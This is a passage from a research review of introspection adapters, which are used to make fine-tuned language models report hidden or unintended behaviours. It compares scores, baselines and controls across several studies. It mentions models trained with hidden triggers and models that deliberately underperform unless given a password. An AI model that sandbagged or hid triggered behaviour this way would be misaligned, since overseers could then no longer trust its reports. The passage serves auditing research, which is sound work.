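A score far below chance is suspicious, because random guessing should score about 33%. The scoring method probably explains much of the shortfall. A program searched each answer for five exact phrases: "substantially safer", "slightly safer", "largely unchanged", "slightly riskier" and "substantially riskier". It marked any answer that didn't contain exactly one of them as wrong.

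None of the 50 question templates lists those phrases. One template offers the options "safer, less safe, or mostly unchanged", but a model that correctly answered "mostly unchanged" would have scored zero, as would a model that answered "I refuse more often now". The trained adapters had been trained on thousands of examples containing the phrases.

The untrained models must have used the phrases sometimes, since the Qwen models' figure fell from 12.9% to 3.6% when the degree also had to be right. But Yoshida and colleagues don't report the answers or how many of them the program rejected, so we can't tell from the figures how much the models knew. Listing the five options in the question would test the untrained models more fairly.

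The researchers also asked for written reports of 200 to 300 words, which do not depend on fixed phrases. A language model compared each report with ten reference reports based on both versions' actual answers. Reports from models with a trained adapter scored higher in all six combinations of model family and test. This is better evidence that training helped, but the adapters had also learned what a typical report contains. In the published example, the reports from both trained adapters begin by saying that the model still refuses most direct requests for help with hacking, which would be true of many models. Scoring the same standard report for every model in a category would show how much of the improvement was specific to each model.

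### An adapter that receives the difference

In each layer, a standard introspection adapter receives the same input as the fine-tuned weights and adds its output to theirs, but it doesn't receive the fine-tuning's contribution as a separate input. Yoshida and colleagues designed a delta-aware adapter that does. In each adapted part of a layer, it takes the output of the original weights and the amount that fine-tuning would add, rescales each, and combines them into a new contribution. The adapter therefore has a record of what the original weights would have done, which Izawa and colleagues' compressed models lacked.

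The table shows how often each method gave the right direction for models outside its training data. The probe used the fine-tuned models' activations.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always the commonest label | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
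| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The most common label was "largely unchanged", and always choosing it beat the standard adapter in three of the four columns. The delta-aware adapter beat that baseline in all four, by 0.9 to 8 points. These margins are small for a test with only 12 Qwen and 9 Gemma models.

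Accuracy favours a method that mostly answers "unchanged", so Yoshida and colleagues also report macro-F1, which weights the three directions equally. On familiar categories in Qwen, always choosing the most common label scored 26.2, compared with 57.9 for the delta-aware adapter, 60.7 for the standard one and 61.4 for the probe. All three methods evidently identified some of the models that had changed. But on new categories in Gemma, the delta-aware adapter scored 26.3, below the 31.3 for guessing, so it seems to have answered "unchanged" nearly every time.

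Results were better for new categories in models that the adapter had trained on. The delta-aware adapter reached 66.9% for Qwen and 61.2% for Gemma, about 23 and 16 points above always guessing the most common label. But its training had already covered how those models changed in nine other categories. If a model had become riskier in most of them, the adapter could identify the model and predict "riskier" again. The probe did about as well, scoring 64.8% for Qwen and 64.7% for Gemma.

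One control experiment deserves more discussion than the researchers give it. They trained a version of the delta-aware adapter that received only the output of the original weights. According to their published equations, the fine-tuning cannot affect this version's answers, which can depend only on the question. Yet on familiar categories in Qwen, it had a macro-F1 of 60.7, higher than the full version's 57.9, though its accuracy was lower (60.6% against 72.6%). If the equations describe the experiment exactly, much of the success on familiar categories came from learning which categories tend to shift. This is general knowledge about fine-tuned models, like the general knowledge about AI assistants that released models applied to themselves.

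On new categories, the full version scored higher on both accuracy (56.3% against 45.1%) and macro-F1 (43.5 against 32.3). This is the study's best evidence that an adapter can use information about a particular model's unintended changes.

### Why assistant claims crowd out the learned behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They call it SAR, for Stabilized Adapter for self-Report. SAR is the adapter that elicited reports from their French-speaking Qwen model once it had learned the behaviour.

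They start from the idea that a fine-tuned model doesn't report its learned behaviour unaided because that behaviour has too little influence on how the model describes itself. Fine-tuning may leave a direction in the activations that represents the behaviour, but the model still answers general questions about itself with claims that long training has reinforced, such as that it is helpful and harmless.

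SAR tries to correct this in three steps:

1. The researchers run the model on up to 500 of its fine-tuning prompts and as many ordinary ones. They subtract the average activations for the second group from those for the first, which gives a direction for the behaviour.
2. They train an adapter on answers to general questions about the model, while rewarding activations that point partly along that direction.
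3. They penalise activations that stray too far from those of a model describing a behaviour in ordinary English. Otherwise the model may perform the behaviour, for instance by answering in French, when it should be describing it.

The adapter produced no correct reports when a random direction replaced the behaviour direction. The content must therefore come from the behaviour direction, since encouragement to confess something would have worked with either. But this doesn't establish that assistant claims crowd the behaviour out. The behaviour direction may be inactive when the question contains no trigger, leaving nothing to crowd out. Weakening the assistant claims without strengthening the behaviour direction would help distinguish the two explanations, because correct reports should then appear if the claims are the obstacle.

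SAR's reports sometimes went beyond its training data. For the copy trained on false trivia answers, the automatic judge classified 420 of 500 reports with SAR as describing a general habit of lying, as in "I tend to say things that are not true". It classified none of the reports with Shenoy and colleagues' adapter that way. The count of 420 is probably much too high, because independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had classified as general.

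### Invented behaviours

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with the earlier introspection adapter on their seven altered copies of Qwen3 14B and an eighth version without a hidden behaviour. They asked the same 100 questions as before and counted a question as a success if any of its five answers described the behaviour. On average, SAR succeeded on 66% of questions and the introspection adapter on 39%.

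The introspection adapter's results ranged from success on every question for a model that inserts French phrases into English answers to success on none for a model that switches to French entirely. When it failed, it usually described a specific behaviour the model did not have, rather than giving a harmless generality. At least 99% of the adapter's answers made this mistake confidently, both for the model that switches to French and for another that phrases its replies as requests for cooperation.

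Across all eight versions, 59% of the introspection adapter's answers described invented behaviours, compared with 29% of SAR's. When Kutsyk and Zieliński recalculated the difference using independent raters' labels, the introspection adapter invented 1.3 to 1.7 times as many behaviours as SAR, so their summary that SAR "roughly halves" inventions overstates SAR's advantage.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter tends to name behaviours from its own training, especially when they attach it to the original model, which has none of them. The loss rewards the right description for every copy, so the adapter gets little training in answering "nothing has changed". When the researchers tested the adapter on two models that deliberately underperform, it described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models that don't do this. But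 it typically added that the model would do better if the user gave a password, a detail from the adapter's training that did not apply to these models.

The details of fine-tuning also mattered. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used a larger LoRA adapter in the first 31 of 40 layers to retrain the model that inserts French phrases, the introspection adapter's success rate fell from 100% to 10%. Extending the larger adapter to all 40 layers did not restore it. SAR stayed between 61% and 81%. The adapter that Izawa and colleagues trained to recognise quantization was similarly fragile.

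An introspection adapter can replace a correct self-report with a wrong one. The version without a hidden behaviour was trained on ordinary answers written by people, which made its own answers more thorough. It described this change correctly on 55% of questions unaided, 72% with SAR and 36% with the introspection adapter. For one version of the French-switching model, the adapter reduced correct reports from 27% to 13%.

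SAR needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Even when its reports identify the behaviour correctly, they often give a made-up condition for it. For example, a model that switched to French after a special marker might attribute the switch to a user greeting it in Spanish.

### The model's own knowledge or an outside reader

A correct report from an adapted model may come from knowledge the model already had but could not express. Or the adapter may have learned to translate traces of fine-tuning into descriptions, as a radiologist can find a stroke on a scan while the patient is unaware of it.

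Shenoy and colleagues favour the first explanation, because very small adapters work. An adapter of the smallest possible size, in a single layer of Qwen3 14B, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. A single fixed vector made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as they were without an adapter. This vector is the same for every copy, so it can't contain a dictionary of behaviours. The model itself must therefore be turning the trace into words. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

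*LoRAcles* provides the strongest evidence that success on AuditBench doesn't require self-knowledge. It trained separate language models to take the weights of a LoRA adapter as input and answer questions about them. These models set a new record on AuditBench, although they too were prone to inventing behaviours and found only the most obvious changes. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025), which introduced the method that Shenoy and colleagues extended, likewise describes its adapter as learning a general mapping from weights to descriptions of behaviour.

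An outside model can look for hidden behaviour without having the original model for comparison. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about tiny networks from their raw weights, without running them. The only oddities in its training were harmless, but its answers could often distinguish networks with a hidden trigger from normal ones. In the easiest test, it caught 94% of the networks with a trigger and wrongly flagged 20% of the normal ones. The networks had only about 2,000 weights each, so the result may not carry over to language models.

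Training can also make a model report a state that it didn't report before. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added patterns associated with pain, sadness or fear to a model's activations while keeping the text identical. Untrained models never named the added state, but models with a trained adapter named it correctly on all 40 new tasks. The information was already inside the model, but it affected the answer only when the trained adapter was present. An adapter's success is therefore poor evidence about what the model could report without it.

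Yoshida and colleagues' design is even closer to an outside reader. In their equations, the delta-aware adapter's output replaces the fine-tuning's usual contribution to each adapted layer. The original model therefore answers the question, with an adapter that reads what fine-tuning would have added. This system may describe the fine-tuned model accurately, but the fine-tuned model is not running in its normal form. With SAR, the researchers find the behaviour direction themselves and then train the model to keep it active, so the model supplies only the wording.

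Shenoy and colleagues took a model that already had an AuditBench behaviour and trained a new introspection adapter on further copies of it. Every copy had the old behaviour, but no training description mentioned it. The adapter still reported it in 8% and 10% of answers for the two behaviours they tried, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. This is hard to explain if an adapter detects only the difference between two sets of weights. Their baseline is the rate without the adapter, which was zero. Because the adapter makes so many false reports, they also need to test it on a model that lacks the behaviour, to measure how often it names that behaviour by chance.

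A model's self-explanations are better evidence of self-knowledge if other models can't explain it as well. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained several models to explain the internal workings of one target model. The target explained itself better than the others did, even when another model was more capable. But models similar to the target also tended to explain it better, so part of the advantage may come from a shared internal format. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Both results concern how a model produces particular answers, which may be easier to report than a lasting change in its tendencies.

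*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) recommends caution even when models appear to have an advantage in reporting on themselves. In the experiments it examines, a simple classifier did as well as the models' self-reports using only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. If a method this simple does as well, the model's report is not evidence that it has special access to its own internal states.

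Atkinson and colleagues' matched models could help show whether an introspection adapter works as an outside reader or mainly helps a model express what its reporting machinery can already reach. For each fictional character, Atkinson and colleagues trained two adapters on the same choices with the same settings and starting values. The one built on an early checkpoint produced inaccurate self-reports, and the one built on a late checkpoint produced accurate ones. Both resulting models contain the learned preferences, so an introspection adapter that works as an outside reader should do about equally well on both. If it mainly helps models express what they can already reach, it should do much better on those built on the late checkpoint. The two groups store their preferences in different layers, so the introspection adapter would need access to every layer for the comparison to be fair.
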